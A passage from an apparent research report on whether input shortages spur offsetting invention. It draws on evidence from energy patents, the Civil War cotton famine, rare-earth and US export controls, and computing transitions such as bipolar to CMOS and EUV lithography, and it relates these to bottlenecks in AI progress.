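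When fuel became more expensive, companies patented more clean technology and less dirty technology. The effect on patents for fuel-saving engine improvements fell in between. Hémous (2024) reports the estimates from this joint work in a lecture, *Green Innovation*. The elasticity with respect to fuel prices was below 0.3 and not statistically significant for fuel-saving engine patents, and about −0.8 for other engine patents. Higher fuel prices did more to shift car makers toward other kinds of car than to make petrol cars more efficient.

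Acemoglu's model predicts this when inputs are good substitutes. A driver can replace a petrol car with an electric one, so expensive fuel shrinks the market for petrol engines and the reward for improving them.

### Who did the inventing

Car companies tended to keep inventing in the area where they already held many patents, whether engines or clean technology. A company was also more likely to patent clean technology if its inventors lived in a country with a strong record in it. Aghion and colleagues call this path dependence. A shift away from a scarce input therefore lasts once it has begun, but the companies with the most experience using that input are slow to begin it.

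Dugoua and Gerarden found the same among individuals. From 1990 to 2019, only about 10 percent of active energy inventors patented in both clean and fossil technologies. About half of all clean patents came from people who had never filed one before, but these newcomers responded less to prices than people already in the field. Dugoua and Gerarden calculated that a lasting 54 percent rise in the gas price, roughly what a carbon price of $51 a tonne would cause, would produce 26 percent more clean patents over ten years. People already in the field would supply 71 percent of the additional patents, people who had never patented anything 23 percent, inventors from fossil energy about 6 percent, and inventors from outside energy essentially none.

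The response to a price change therefore depends a good deal on how many specialists already work on the problem. If there are few, a higher reward has little effect at first. Newcomers respond more over time. Dugoua and Gerarden found that the elasticity of entry for first-time inventors was 0.26 with a one-year delay and 0.62 when they added up the effect over three years. Their ten-year calculation assumes that entry responds no more in the long run than it does over those three years, so its result may be too low.

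### What happened to other kinds of progress

Because Popp's outcome was a share, the study shows that energy prices changed what Americans invented, but not that they invented more. In the estimates from Ley and colleagues, green patents rose by 3.4 percent after a 10 percent price increase, while the ratio of green to other patents rose by 4.8 percent. Together these imply that other patents fell by more than 1 percent. The two figures come from separate regressions, so this is only a hint, but a small fall in a very large category could cancel the whole gain in green patents.

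Hassler and colleagues looked for the same tradeoff in the whole US economy. Energy's share of output was about 3 percent in 1949, fell slowly until the 1970s, jumped with the oil shocks and fell again after 1981. It followed the price of fuel very closely. If businesses had been able to replace energy quickly with labour or machines, they would have bought much less of it when the price rose, and the share would have moved less. They conclude that businesses can make almost no such substitution over a year or so.

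If capital and labour can barely substitute for energy, output per unit of energy is a good guide to the economy's energy-saving technology. This technology hardly improved for decades before 1973, then improved rapidly. Progress in technology that saves capital and labour slowed in the 1970s, and the two series moved in opposite directions for most of the period. A model in which a fixed number of researchers switch from one problem to another predicts this pattern.

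Without the switch, energy's share of income would approach 100 percent as fuel ran out. With it, the long-run share is about 7 percent in the 2019 version of the study, and consumption grows about 1.9 percent a year, only a little slower than before. Hassler and colleagues write in the 2021 published version that growth can continue even if energy prices rise forever. This is the closest energy research comes to supporting the strong claim, because in Acemoglu's formula a near-zero elasticity of substitution also implies that invention eventually offsets almost the whole shortage relative to other inputs. But the offset took many years, and part of it came from slower progress elsewhere.

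There are reasons to doubt the size of the effect. Output per unit of energy also rises when an economy moves from steel to services, and Hassler and colleagues don't try to separate this from better technology. The slowdown of the 1970s also may not have resulted from energy research. Economists have proposed many other causes, and one large episode doesn't provide enough data to distinguish among them.

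Moving researchers into energy may have gained little overall, depending on what they would otherwise have done. Popp estimated that a typical energy patent eventually saved industry $14.5 million, while companies spent about $2.25 million on research for each patent. But he also notes that research in other fields brings society similar returns.

### From patents to energy saved

Patents are a convenient but imprecise measure of invention. Most have little commercial value, and some companies keep their inventions secret instead of patenting them. The willingness to patent also varies between industries and over time, and Popp's use of patent shares only partly corrects for this. In a study that Popp describes, American industries with higher pollution-control costs spent more on research but did not file more patents.

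Patent counts can also mislead about the quality of inventions. Before 1990, US rules required most new coal power stations to install scrubbers that removed 90 percent of the sulphur dioxide from their smoke. Engineers had no reason to beat 90 percent, so they patented many ways to make scrubbers cheaper to run. The 1990 Clean Air Act instead let companies trade permits to pollute. Patenting on scrubbers then fell, but scrubbers began to remove more, and in 1995 power companies installed 11 that removed at least 95 percent.

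To estimate the effect on energy use, Popp combined the patent estimates with the energy bills of 13 energy-intensive industries. He found that new inventions accounted for about a third of the fall in energy use after a price rise. The rest came from using other inputs instead of energy.

Linn, in *Energy Prices and the Adoption of Energy-Saving Technology*, measured adoption directly by comparing new American factories with existing ones between 1963 and 1997. A 10 percent rise in energy prices led new factories to adopt technology that reduced their energy demand by about 1 percent. At that rate, a doubling of prices, which would raise energy's share of patents by 28 percent, would cut a new factory's energy use by only about 7 percent.

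## What happened when an input was suddenly cut off?

After 1973, energy was expensive but usually still available. A few times since the 19th century, a war or a government has cut an industry off from an input within months. These cutoffs are a cleaner test of induced innovation than a general price rise, because the cause comes from outside the industry at a known date, and economists can compare businesses that lost the input with similar ones that kept it.

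### British mills without American cotton

In 1860 cotton textiles were Britain's largest manufacturing industry, and 77 percent of its raw cotton came from the United States and 17 percent from India. The American Civil War began in April 1861, and the Union navy blockaded the Southern ports. India was the only other country that could send large amounts, and by 1862 it supplied 74 percent of British cotton imports.

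Indian cotton was much harder to use. Its small seeds clung to the fibre, and the saw gins that removed the seeds from American cotton tore the Indian kind to pieces. Traders in India also mixed in dirt and salt water to make the bales heavier.

To see how inventors responded, Hanlon collected British patent applications from 1855 to 1876 (*Necessity is the Mother of Invention*, 2014). Three kinds of machinery mattered most for Indian cotton: gins, machines for opening up and beating the compressed fibre, and the parts of carding machines that took out dirt. Hanlon compared them with 19 other kinds of machinery for preparing and spinning fibre, which the switch to Indian cotton should have affected much less.

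Before the war, the three kinds of machinery made up about 4 to 6 percent of the patents in the whole group. Their share rose above 15 percent during the war, peaked in 1863 and was back to 6 percent by 1867. Patenting on them, relative to the other machinery, ran at about 3.5 times its pre-war rate. Hanlon repeated the calculation for all 1,540 possible sets of three from the 22 kinds of machinery, and almost none showed as large a rise.

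How quickly inventors responded depended on how much they had to change. Patents on dirt removal rose first, because many covered new parts for existing machines. Dobson & Barlow, a large machine maker in Bolton, took orders during the war to alter at least 1,085 carding machines. Patents on gins did not peak until 1863–64. Inventors often had to design an entirely new gin, and British companies had little experience with gins because most American cotton was ginned in America before it was shipped. Dobson & Barlow's order books show no gins before the war and four different designs within about four years of its start.

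For most of 1861, people in the trade thought the disruption would be brief. By 1862, some expected that the end of slavery would make American cotton permanently scarcer, which gave them a reason to pay for new machinery even if the war ended soon.

These inventors worked on the replacement, Indian cotton, rather than on getting more yarn out of American cotton. Acemoglu's model predicts this when two inputs are good substitutes. It also predicts that if the elasticity of substitution is about 2, new technology will eventually return the replacement's relative price to its old level, however plentiful the replacement has become. An earlier estimate of the elasticity between Indian and American cotton was 1.96. The price of Indian cotton relative to American fell sharply at the start of the war, began to recover in October 1862, and from 1863 stayed at or above its pre-war level for about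 a decade. Brazilian and Egyptian cotton also became more plentiful relative to American, but they were too minor to attract many inventors, and their relative prices mostly stayed low.

The timing is a weakness in this explanation, because the price began to recover before many of the new gins existed. Hanlon answers that merchants could store cotton for up to a year and knew that better machines were coming. Hanlon also concedes that manufacturers may have learned by building the machines, without deliberately choosing what to invent.

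### Rare earths and the search for ways to use less

Rare earths are much harder to replace than one kind of cotton. In 2009 China mined 98 percent of the world's supply. In July 2010 its government cut the export quota for the rest of the year by 72 percent, and in September it halted shipments to Japan during a dispute over a fishing boat. Prices rose tenfold for some of the metals and 45-fold for cerium. They peaked in 2011 but stayed high for about five years, until China dropped its quotas after losing a case at the World Trade Organization.

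To measure each manufacturing industry's exposure, Alfaro and colleagues estimated how much of each rare earth it needed, including the amounts in the parts it bought, and multiplied this by a score for how hard the element is to replace. They used a language model to identify patents for using rare earths more efficiently or avoiding them. They then checked whether the more exposed industries changed their behavior after 2010.

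Outside China, an industry with exposure one standard deviation above average had 7.4 percent more of these patents after the shock, relative to less exposed industries. Its exports also grew 0.35 percentage points a year faster. The export gain was larger in Europe and Japan than in the United States, where it was too small to distinguish from zero. In Japan, productivity grew 0.5 percentage points a year faster, according to *When supply shocks to essential inputs spur innovation*, the same team's summary for a general audience.

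Electric cars and wind turbines, which use rare-earth magnets, were also spreading in these years and could have caused the surge in patenting. Two findings make that less likely. The more exposed industries inside China, which still had easy access to the metals, showed no clear rise in patents or exports, although the Chinese patent estimate is very imprecise. The surge also disappeared after 2015, when the restrictions ended but demand for electric cars continued.

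Inventors responded faster than miners. As early as 2010, companies including Toyota, Honda and Hitachi announced plans for products with fewer rare earths or none. About a year after prices peaked, the Korean company Daesung Electric applied for a patent on a position sensor that needed no rare-earth magnet, citing the price rise. A processing plant in Malaysia that the government approved in 2007 did not begin production until 2013. The Mountain Pass mine in California reopened, closed again when its owner went bankrupt, and resumed work in 2018, three years after the export limits ended.

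### Losing goods and losing knowledge

In June 2007 the United States restricted exports to China of 59 categories of products with both civilian and military uses. The draft rule had covered 77 categories, but officials dropped 18. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese companies that had imported any of the controlled products before 2007 with companies that had imported only the dropped ones, following both groups up to 2013.

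The rule reduced imports of the controlled products from the United States by 89.5 percent relative to the comparison companies. Liu and colleagues also studied Chinese manufacturers that sold similar products to the affected importers. The table gives the change in each group relative to its own comparison group.

| Outcome | Companies that lost the imports | Their Chinese suppliers |
|---|---|---|
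| Spending on research and development (R&D) | +49.1% | no clear change |
| All patent applications | +41.3% | no clear change |
| Patents related to the controlled products | +65.1% | +361% |
| Patents on other subjects | +41.6% | no clear change |
| Inventors named on patents | +30.4% | slight rise |

The share of companies doing any research rose sharply within two years, and patenting was still higher six years after the rule. The importers invented across many fields, perhaps because they were redesigning their products around what they could still buy. Their suppliers concentrated on the missing goods, which customers suddenly had few other places to buy.

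The 361 percent increase is small in absolute terms, at about 0.07 extra patent applications a year per supplier from a starting level of about 0.02. Liu and colleagues also had no record of who supplied whom before 2014, so they applied the 2014 network to the earlier years. Some companies may have become suppliers by 2014 because they had already invented a replacement, which would exaggerate the effect.

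The two groups of importers in the main comparison may have differed in ways that affected their research, because officials dropped products that had less military use or were easier to get elsewhere. When Liu and colleagues compared only companies with very similar histories, patents still rose, but the increase in R&D spending was no longer statistically significant. Patents that the Chinese patent office later granted also increased, which suggests that the companies were not just copying foreign technology.

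The Entity List, another American export control, seems to have had the opposite effect. It names foreign organisations that need a US government licence to receive certain American goods and technology. The number of Chinese firms on it rose from 3 in 1997 to 345 in 2022. *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank study by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), matched firms that joined the list in or after 2013 with Chinese firms in the same sector that had similar patent records. The listed firms went on to file 9.9 percent fewer patents. With more weight on patents that later inventors cited often, the fall was 14 percent.

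The entire fall came from firms that had worked with American inventors before they were added to the list. The other firms on the list filed more patents than the firms they were matched with. After listing, firms had fewer American and European co-inventors per patent and more from richer Asian economies such as Japan and South Korea, but these new partners did not make up the difference. Firms that already held many patents lost less.

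American firms provide a partial check. Those in the same technical fields as the listed Chinese firms did not patent less overall, but those that had worked with Chinese inventors did. The firms that patented less could still buy American goods freely. Some may have lost Chinese customers or components, but the loss of research partners is a simpler explanation for why the decline was concentrated among them.

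One control therefore cut off components, and the other cut off research partners. A company that can no longer buy a component still has its engineers, and they know what the component does, that it can be made, and roughly what it is worth. The shortage makes their work more valuable without making them less able to do it. A company that loses its research partners also has more reason to invent, but it has lost some of the people who would do the inventing, along with know-how that was never written down.

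AI chips probably fall in between, because researchers also need them for experiments. The American limits on chip exports to China since 2022 therefore restrict both a product and a research tool.

The contrast between goods and knowledge fits the evidence, but the two studies differ in other ways that could also explain their results. The Entity List cuts off goods as well as knowledge. Huawei, the largest Chinese company on it, lost Google's phone services and access to the most advanced chips. The US government chose the firms on the list individually, whereas the 2007 rule affected any company that used certain products. Firms under scrutiny may also have started keeping more inventions secret. Liu and colleagues counted both full patents and utility models, a type of Chinese patent with a lower bar for inventiveness, while Cao and colleagues counted only full patents.

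Other research on the Entity List disagrees with Cao and colleagues, and with itself:

- *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* reports more patents and more R&D among publicly traded Chinese companies on the list between 2017 and 2022.
- *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* finds that R&D rose 16.58 percent relative to company size in the year after listing, partly because of government subsidies.
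- Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, find no increase in R&D between 2015 and 2022.
- Yu, Wang and Zhang (2022), in *Research on the Influence of Export Control on Chinese Enterprise Innovation*, find that controls damaged innovation at first but pushed companies into more research of their own in the long run.

Some of these results are compatible. A company that has lost its partners may have to spend more on research to get fewer results, so R&D spending can rise while patents fall. Subsidies also differ from the mechanism in Acemoglu's model, because the money comes from a government that wants to defeat the sanctions, not from customers who want the product. But the studies of patents contradict each other. Cao and colleagues are more convincing because they matched firms on their earlier patenting and found where the fall was concentrated. Their result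 still deserves less weight than one that several teams had reproduced.

### Whether the inventions made up for the loss

British cotton output fell by as much as half during the war and left hundreds of thousands of people without work or on short hours. The machines came quickly by most standards but did not prevent these losses. Output recovered only after 1865, when total imports returned to normal. The new machinery probably helped then, because American shipments stayed low until 1870 and the mills were still using a lot of Indian cotton.

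Hanlon's figures on waste allow a rough estimate of what the inventions contributed. In 1862 British mills lost about 22 percent of the weight of Indian cotton as waste, compared with just under 10 percent for other cotton. By 1866–68 they lost between 15.5 and 17.9 percent of the Indian cotton, so they got 5 to 8 percent more yarn from each pound. If the supply of cotton halves, the formula for the share of a loss that invention recovers gives 7 to 12 percent for an improvement of that size. The true figure is higher, because the calculation ignores Indian cotton that mills could not have used at all without the new machines. Even so, it is far below what the strong claim that a shortage barely delays progress would require.

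Some of the damage lasted for decades. Hanlon's *Temporary Shocks and Persistent Effects in Urban Economies* (2016) found that the population of towns with more than a tenth of their workers in cotton grew by 8 to 14 percentage points less in the 1860s than that of other towns. Before the war, the cotton towns had been growing by 20 to 22 percent a decade. They later returned to that rate but never exceeded it, so they had not made up the lost population by 1901. An earlier version of the study, *Temporary Shocks and Persistent Effects in the Urban System* (2014), found that about half of the lost job growth was outside cotton textiles. Bankruptcies spread mainly to the mills' suppliers, including the machinery makers that had to design the new equipment.

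The Chinese companies that lost access to American products in 2007 did not fully replace them from abroad, as their imports of those products from all countries combined fell by 55.4 percent. They may have bought more from Chinese suppliers, which would not appear in customs records. Their sales were 3.4 percent lower than those of the comparison companies, and their capital was 5.7 percent lower. These losses look small next to the fall in imports, but it is unclear from the data whether invention kept them small or the companies had never depended much on the products.

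China also had many engineers who could work on the problem. Most research on how sanctions affect invention comes from countries with that advantage, partly because, as Liu and colleagues point out, places such as Iran and North Korea publish little data. One study they cite found that trade sanctions on North Korea reduced its output and real income. The well-documented cases therefore probably make recovery look more common than it is.

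Rare earths come closest to a full recovery. In a model of world trade by Alfaro and colleagues, China's export limits caused considerable losses of output and welfare in other countries, but almost all of the loss disappeared when inventors responded to the limits. They set the strength of that response to match the patents they observed, so the result depends on whether those patents saved as much material as the model assumes. The export figures don't show whether the recovery was nearly complete. They compare more exposed industries with less exposed ones, so they would look the same if every industry had lost something and the most exposed had lost least.

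Manufacturers also tend to use tiny quantities of rare earths, so the metals probably meet Acemoglu's cost-share condition for scarcity to raise total invention. A car company can pay ten times as much for a few metals and still have money for research. Chips are one of an AI developer's largest costs, so a similar price rise would leave much less money for finding ways around it.

For some uses of rare earths, no adequate substitute appeared. Alfaro and colleagues write that no other known element can replace europium as the red phosphor in monitors, or erbium in the lasers that boost signals along fibre-optic cables. Electric cars can use ordinary ferrite magnets, but their motors would be about 30 percent heavier. Higher prices gave companies a strong reason to use less of these metals, and sometimes they did, but they still depended on them.

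Once Chinese exports resumed, much of the pressure to end dependence on them was gone. China still controls about 60 percent of rare-earth mining and 90 percent of processing. In April 2025, in response to new American tariffs, it again restricted exports of six rare earths and the magnets that contain them.

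## When earlier computing technologies reached their limits, did new ones take over in time?

Wars and export bans cut off supplies of cotton and rare earths. Computing has more often run into limits of its own, when a technology nears what physics or cost allows and its improvement slows. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) makes the well-known argument that these limits hardly matter: "Each time one paradigm runs out of steam, another picks up the pace." Such a replacement, in which a different technology continues the improvement, is a paradigm handoff. If handoffs always came on time, AI forecasters could largely ignore bottlenecks.

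### Kurzweil's five paradigms

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author, plotted how many instructions per second 49 calculators and computers from the 20th century could perform for each $1,000 of their price. The machines used five technologies: electromechanical calculators like those used in the 1890 US census, relays (electrically operated switches), vacuum tubes, separate transistors, and integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one chip. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by about 2000.

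Kurzweil argues that each computing technology follows an S-curve. It improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off, and by then the next one is taking over. He counts Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, as the fifth curve. He expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to follow.

The essay's mathematical model assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge of how to build computers, and that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. Together these assumptions produce exponential growth. No term in the equations represents a technology reaching its limits or another replacing it, so the case that new technologies take over from old ones rests on the history.

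The move from vacuum tubes to transistors was less tidy than it looks on the chart. Bell Labs built the first transistor in 1947, when electronic computers barely existed. Computer makers adopted transistors in the 1950s, although the early ones were hardly cheaper than tubes, which were hot, bulky and unreliable. Kurzweil gave a simpler account in an interview, Edge's *The Singularity*, saying that engineers shrank tubes until they could no longer keep the vacuum, and then a different method came along.

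Critics have also questioned the growth rates. According to the economist Kling, data that Ilkka Tuomi assembled in 2002 suggest that computing doubled closer to every three years than every 18 months. Over 30 years, the slower rate would produce a thousandfold gain instead of a millionfold one. Tuomi also argued in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* that economic and social demand had played a limited role in the chip industry. If so, the industry's record is weak evidence about how scarcity affects invention.

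Kurzweil forecast that by about 2023, $1,000 would buy 2e16 calculations a second, his estimate for a human brain. In that year Nvidia's fastest consumer graphics card cost about $1,600 and did about 8e13 32-bit operations a second, roughly 400 times fewer per dollar than he forecast. Counting lower-precision operations, which are good enough for many AI models, would narrow the gap but not close it. Computing kept getting cheaper, but much more slowly than Kurzweil expected.

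### Mainframes that got slower

IBM's replacement of bipolar transistors in its mainframes, the large computers on which banks and airlines process transactions, is unusually well documented. IBM built mainframes from these transistors, which switch quickly but use a lot of power, until the early 1990s. Faster machines needed more circuits, which gave off more heat, and the transistors leaked more current as they shrank. By 1990 IBM, Fujitsu and Hitachi were all cooling their biggest machines with water. According to *The History of the Mainframe*, a talk by three former IBM employees (Guadagno, Nasser and Price, 2025), bipolar performance was doubling only about every four years, and IBM could not afford to build the next bipolar plant.

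The replacement was CMOS, which pairs two kinds of transistor. One of them is off whenever the circuit is idle, so almost no current flows. Two researchers at the chip company Fairchild described it in 1963. It was slow, so manufacturers first used it in large volumes for digital watches and portable instruments. According to the Computer History Museum's *1963*, CMOS first seriously challenged bipolar speed in 1978, when a Hitachi engineer described a fast CMOS memory chip. In the 1990s, CMOS mainframe processors were doubling in performance every 12 to 24 months, according to figures from Webb in *IBM zSeries Mainframes*.

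IBM announced its last bipolar mainframe in 1993 and its first CMOS one in 1994. The new machine was about a sixth as fast. The table gives Guadagno and colleagues' figures for the largest system in each year, in millions of instructions per second (MIPS). The last column projects later speeds from the growth between 1982 (24 MIPS) and 1993 (405 MIPS).

| Year | Largest new IBM system | 1982–93 trend |
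|---|---|---|
| 1993 (bipolar) | 405 | 405 |
| 1994 (CMOS) | 66 | 520 |
| 1995 | 186 | 680 |
| 1996 | 413 | 880 |
| 1997 | 505 | 1,130 |
| 1998 | 1,148 | 1,460 |
| 1999 | 1,719 | 1,890 |
| 2002 | 3,413 | 4,090 |
| 2003 | 9,138 | 5,290 |

The length of the gap depends on the comparison. CMOS machines matched the last bipolar system in 1997, according to Slegel and Averill (1999), two of the IBM engineers who designed the next model. That is a gap of three years. IBM did not catch up with the earlier trend until 2003, a decade after the last bipolar machine. That trend is a demanding standard, because bipolar technology was already improving more slowly and could not have kept it up either. But a customer who had planned on the usual growth would have faced the longer gap.

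IBM eased its transition from bipolar to CMOS by continuing to sell bipolar machines to customers who needed the speed and by letting customers link several CMOS machines together, but it still lost business. Hitachi chose an improved chip that mixed bipolar and CMOS circuits, and for three or four years its processors were three to four times as fast as the CMOS alternative, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Shift of mainframe CPUs to CMOS*. The trade journalist Timothy Prickett Morgan reported in 1998 that the 4 percent of customers with the heaviest workloads bought 40 percent of new mainframe capacity each year. Hitachi had won about half of that business, up from its usual 5 to 10 percent. IBM also cut about half its workforce in New York's Hudson Valley, partly because of a general slump in mainframes.

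Later in 1998 IBM sped up its newest processor to about 150 MIPS, matching Hitachi's. Hitachi soon gave up and bought CMOS chips from IBM. By then CMOS systems needed far fewer chips and much less power. Guadagno and colleagues compare a bipolar system that had 5,960 chips and drew 144 kilovolt-amperes with a CMOS system that had 30 chips and drew 5.

IBM switched to CMOS because bipolar chips had reached their limit, but that limit did not prompt the invention of CMOS, which was already 30 years old. Makers of watches, memory chips and personal computers had paid for most of its improvement, for their own reasons. Without those industries, IBM would have had a much weaker alternative to bipolar chips.

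### The end of automatic speed increases

CMOS ran into its own power problem about ten years later. For decades, smaller transistors had been faster without making chips hotter, a relationship named after Robert Dennard, the IBM engineer who described it in 1974. Hennessy (2020), a computer architect, gives the formula behind it, in which a transistor's power use is proportional to *f* × *C* × *V*². Here *f* is the clock frequency (how many times a second the chip steps through its work), *C* is the capacitance (how much charge the transistor stores per volt), and *V* is the voltage.

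Each new generation of chips shrank transistor dimensions to about 0.7 of their previous size. Capacitance and voltage fell in the same proportion, and frequency rose about 1.4-fold. Power is proportional to frequency times capacitance times voltage squared, so each transistor used 1.4 × 0.7 × 0.7², or about half, of its old power. Twice as many transistors fit on the same area, so the heat per square millimetre stayed the same.

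The voltage could not keep falling. A transistor needs a certain voltage to turn on, and lowering that threshold increases the current that leaks through when the transistor is off, roughly tenfold for each tenth of a volt. Once the voltage stopped falling, a smaller transistor with 0.7 times the capacitance, running at 1.4 times the frequency, would have used about the same power as before, while twice as many shared the same area. The heat per square millimetre would have doubled with every generation, so designers stopped raising the frequency.

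Chip makers had expected clock speeds to keep rising. In a 1997 press release, *Government-Industry Partnership To Develop Advanced Lithography Technology*, Intel predicted that its 2011 processor would have a billion transistors and run at over 10 gigahertz (GHz), or 10 billion steps a second. In 2004 it cancelled a faster version of its main desktop chip, and in 2005 it began selling chips with two processors, or cores, instead. Intel was about right on the transistors, but its 2011 chips ran at 3 to 4 GHz.

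Single-core speed grew about 52 percent a year until 2003, about 23 percent a year from then until 2011, and about 12 percent a year after that, according to lecture slides from Simon Fraser University. At those rates, a single core in 2018 was more than 40 times slower than it would have been on the old trend, and nobody has restored the old rate. Some engineers thought the slowdown was worse. Preshing (2012), in *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance*, reports that Bill Dally of Nvidia had predicted growth of 19 percent a year and then put the real figure closer to 5 percent.

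Chip makers used the extra transistors to add cores, which helps only if a program's work can be divided among them. Under Amdahl's law, if a fraction *s* of the work must run in sequence, *n* cores speed the program up by at most 1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*). When a tenth of the work is sequential, 64 cores make the program at most 8.8 times faster, and no number of cores can make it ten times faster.

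Before 2004, most software ran faster on each new chip without any changes. Afterwards, programmers had to rewrite it to use multiple cores, and even then some tasks could not benefit much. Transistor counts kept rising with Moore's Law, but *The Economic Impact of Moore's Law* (2023) reports that firms whose software did not suit the new chips gained much less from them.

Graphics processors (GPUs) solved a different part of the problem. They contain many simple cores, and Nvidia and others had been selling them for video games since the 1990s. Training an AI model consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and this work divides well among such cores. Researchers began using GPUs widely for training after 2012, about eight years after Intel gave up on faster clocks. The performance per dollar of the AI chips descended from GPUs now improves by about 49 percent a year, according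 to the Epoch AI estimate given earlier, which is close to the old rate for single cores.

After the handoff, progress therefore came in a different measure, the amount of arithmetic a chip can do in parallel. This was lucky for AI, because few other important programs are so easy to divide into parallel parts. The change did not speed up work that has to happen in sequence, and such work also causes the latency wall on AI training. AI developers may have made a similar change of measure when they moved effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks.

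### Printing smaller circuits

Moore's law also depended on printing ever smaller transistors. Chip makers do this by lithography, shining light through a patterned mask and using a lens to project the pattern onto a silicon wafer. The size of the finest detail they can print is proportional to the wavelength of the light divided by the numerical aperture of the lens, a measure of how wide an angle of light the lens handles. Around 2000 the best machines were moving to a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm), and the industry planned to go next to 157 nm and then to extreme ultraviolet light (EUV) at 13.5 nm.

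The move to 157 nm lithography failed. The lenses had to be made of calcium fluoride, and experiments on prototypes showed that the material bends light of different polarisations by different amounts, which blurs the image. This is a property of the crystal itself, so better manufacturing couldn't remove it. Intel dropped the technology in May 2003, four years before it was due in factories. Opto & Laser Europe (2003) reported that few in the industry were prepared for the decision. By some estimates, the companies developing the machines had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars.

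Immersion lithography kept chipmaking on schedule by filling the gap between lens and wafer with a thin layer of water. Light has a shorter wavelength in water than in air, so the lens can print finer detail. Microscope makers had used the technique in the 17th century, and IBM had described it for lithography in the 1980s. *How immersion lithography saved Moore's Law* (Hofman, 2023), an article for the Dutch machine maker ASML, says the idea came up again in December 2001 at a conference about the troubled 157 nm machines. ASML had a prototype by autumn 2003 and a machine for volume production in 2006.

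The table shows why chip makers no longer needed 157 nm light. The second row assumes the same lens aperture as the first.

| Machine | Wavelength (nm) | Numerical aperture | Wavelength ÷ aperture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 193 nm in air | 193 | 0.93 | 208 |
| 157 nm in air | 157 | 0.93 | 169 |
| 193 nm in water, 2006 | 193 | 1.20 | 161 |
| 193 nm in water, later | 193 | 1.35 | 143 |
| EUV | 13.5 | 0.33 | 41 |

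This is probably the best example in computing of a limit prompting a quick solution. But immersion was a technique that had been set aside, like the energy ideas that inventors revived in 1973, and it was quick partly because chip makers could keep nearly everything else, including the existing masks, light-sensitive coatings and most of the optics.

Immersion lithography was only a stopgap. Within a few years chip makers needed finer detail than it could print in one pass, so they split a single layer of a chip into several simpler patterns and printed them one after another. This multi-patterning made chips more expensive. Chip makers had expected extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography to arrive in time to avoid it.

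The Japanese researcher Hiroo Kinoshita projected the first EUV images in the mid-1980s, to a sceptical audience. In 1997 Intel and its partners committed $250 million and hoped to have EUV in factories early in the next decade. According to *Partners Unveil First Extreme Ultraviolet Chip-Making Machine* (2001), Intel expected processors made with EUV in 2005–2006. By August 2004 it was aiming for 2009 (Intel, 2004). Samsung began production with EUV in 2018, and the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC began volume production in 2019.

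The delay came mostly from engineering problems, not from a lack of interest or money. Almost every material absorbs EUV light, so the machines need a vacuum inside and mirrors instead of lenses. To make the light, a laser hits 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, twice each, and turns them into a plasma 40 times hotter than the surface of the sun. For years this source was too dim to print wafers quickly enough to pay for the machine. In 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed to help fund ASML's research and bought stakes in the company. Hofman (2022) recounts in *Making EUV* that Jos Benschop, ASML's head of technology, once predicted volume production would start in 2006 and later called it "13 years late".

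In the 1990s, industry experts also wrongly expected 193 nm light to be obsolete by 2006. With water immersion and multi-patterning, it was still printing the most advanced chips in 2018. Chip makers avoided a gap because the old technology reached its limit about as late as its successor arrived. Progress still fell behind Moore's 1975 projection, which implied about 15 times as many transistors as the largest Intel processors had by 2018.

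### What it cost to keep Moore's law going

Moore's law looks smooth across these changes in technology, but sustaining it took more and more researchers. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates that doubling the density of transistors now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The 2017 draft estimated that research productivity, defined as the growth rate of density divided by the number of researchers, falls by about 6.8 percent a year, as The Register reported in *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017). At that rate, each researcher's output halves about every ten years. By the same measure, a research force of the early-1970s size would now need about 36 years for a doubling that the industry expects in two.

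Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on the draft, makes a reasonable objection. Density had doubled about 25 times since the early 1970s, a 32-million-fold increase, and a doubling today adds vastly more transistors than one did then. It is therefore odd to expect the same number of people to deliver the same percentage gain each time. Whether ideas have become "harder to find" depends partly on whether one measures progress in percentage gains or in transistors added.

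The objection makes little difference to a forecast about bottlenecks. The percentage growth continued only because chip companies increased their number of researchers by about 7 percent a year for more than four decades, and their sales grew fast enough to pay for it. That spending covered immersion and EUV lithography as well as the attempts that failed. An industry that reaches a limit after its revenue or supply of researchers has stopped growing would probably not get the same result.

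### Limits seen in advance

Kurzweil's argument depends on technologies following S-curves, because a recognisable levelling-off is the signal for the next one to take over. In 2005, *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation*, by the marketing scholars Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis, tested this on 14 technologies in four markets, including computer memory, monitors and printers. Most did not follow a single S-curve. Performance typically stayed flat for long periods and then jumped, and the performance of rival technologies sometimes crossed more than once or never crossed.

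On this evidence, an observer can't tell from a flat stretch in a technology's progress whether it is finished or about to jump. IBM's engineers were right in 1993 that bipolar technology was finished, but the lithography industry was wrong a few years later to think the same of 193 nm light. Lithography's progress looks much like the steps that Sood and Tellis describe.

Engineers can sometimes foresee a technology's limit before its progress slows. In *The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution* (1980), the historian Edward Constant called this a "presumptive anomaly", in which the existing technology still works well but science implies that it will fail under future conditions or that something quite different would do much better. By the late 1920s, aerodynamic theory suggested that streamlined aircraft could fly at close to the speed of sound, where propellers lose efficiency. Frank Whittle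 applied for a patent on a jet engine in 1930, when ordinary aircraft flew at a fraction of that speed, and the first jet aircraft flew in Germany in 1939.

Research on EUV began in the same way, because the wavelength of light set a limit that anyone in the industry could calculate. Forecasts of the latency wall, or of when AI developers will run out of text, give a similar early warning. A warning lets inventors start early but doesn't make the problem easier. EUV's developers had more than 20 years of warning and still finished 13 years late. Companies also don't always act on a warning. The formula behind the limit on clock speeds was already 30 years old when Intel had to change its plans.

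### Technologies with no successor

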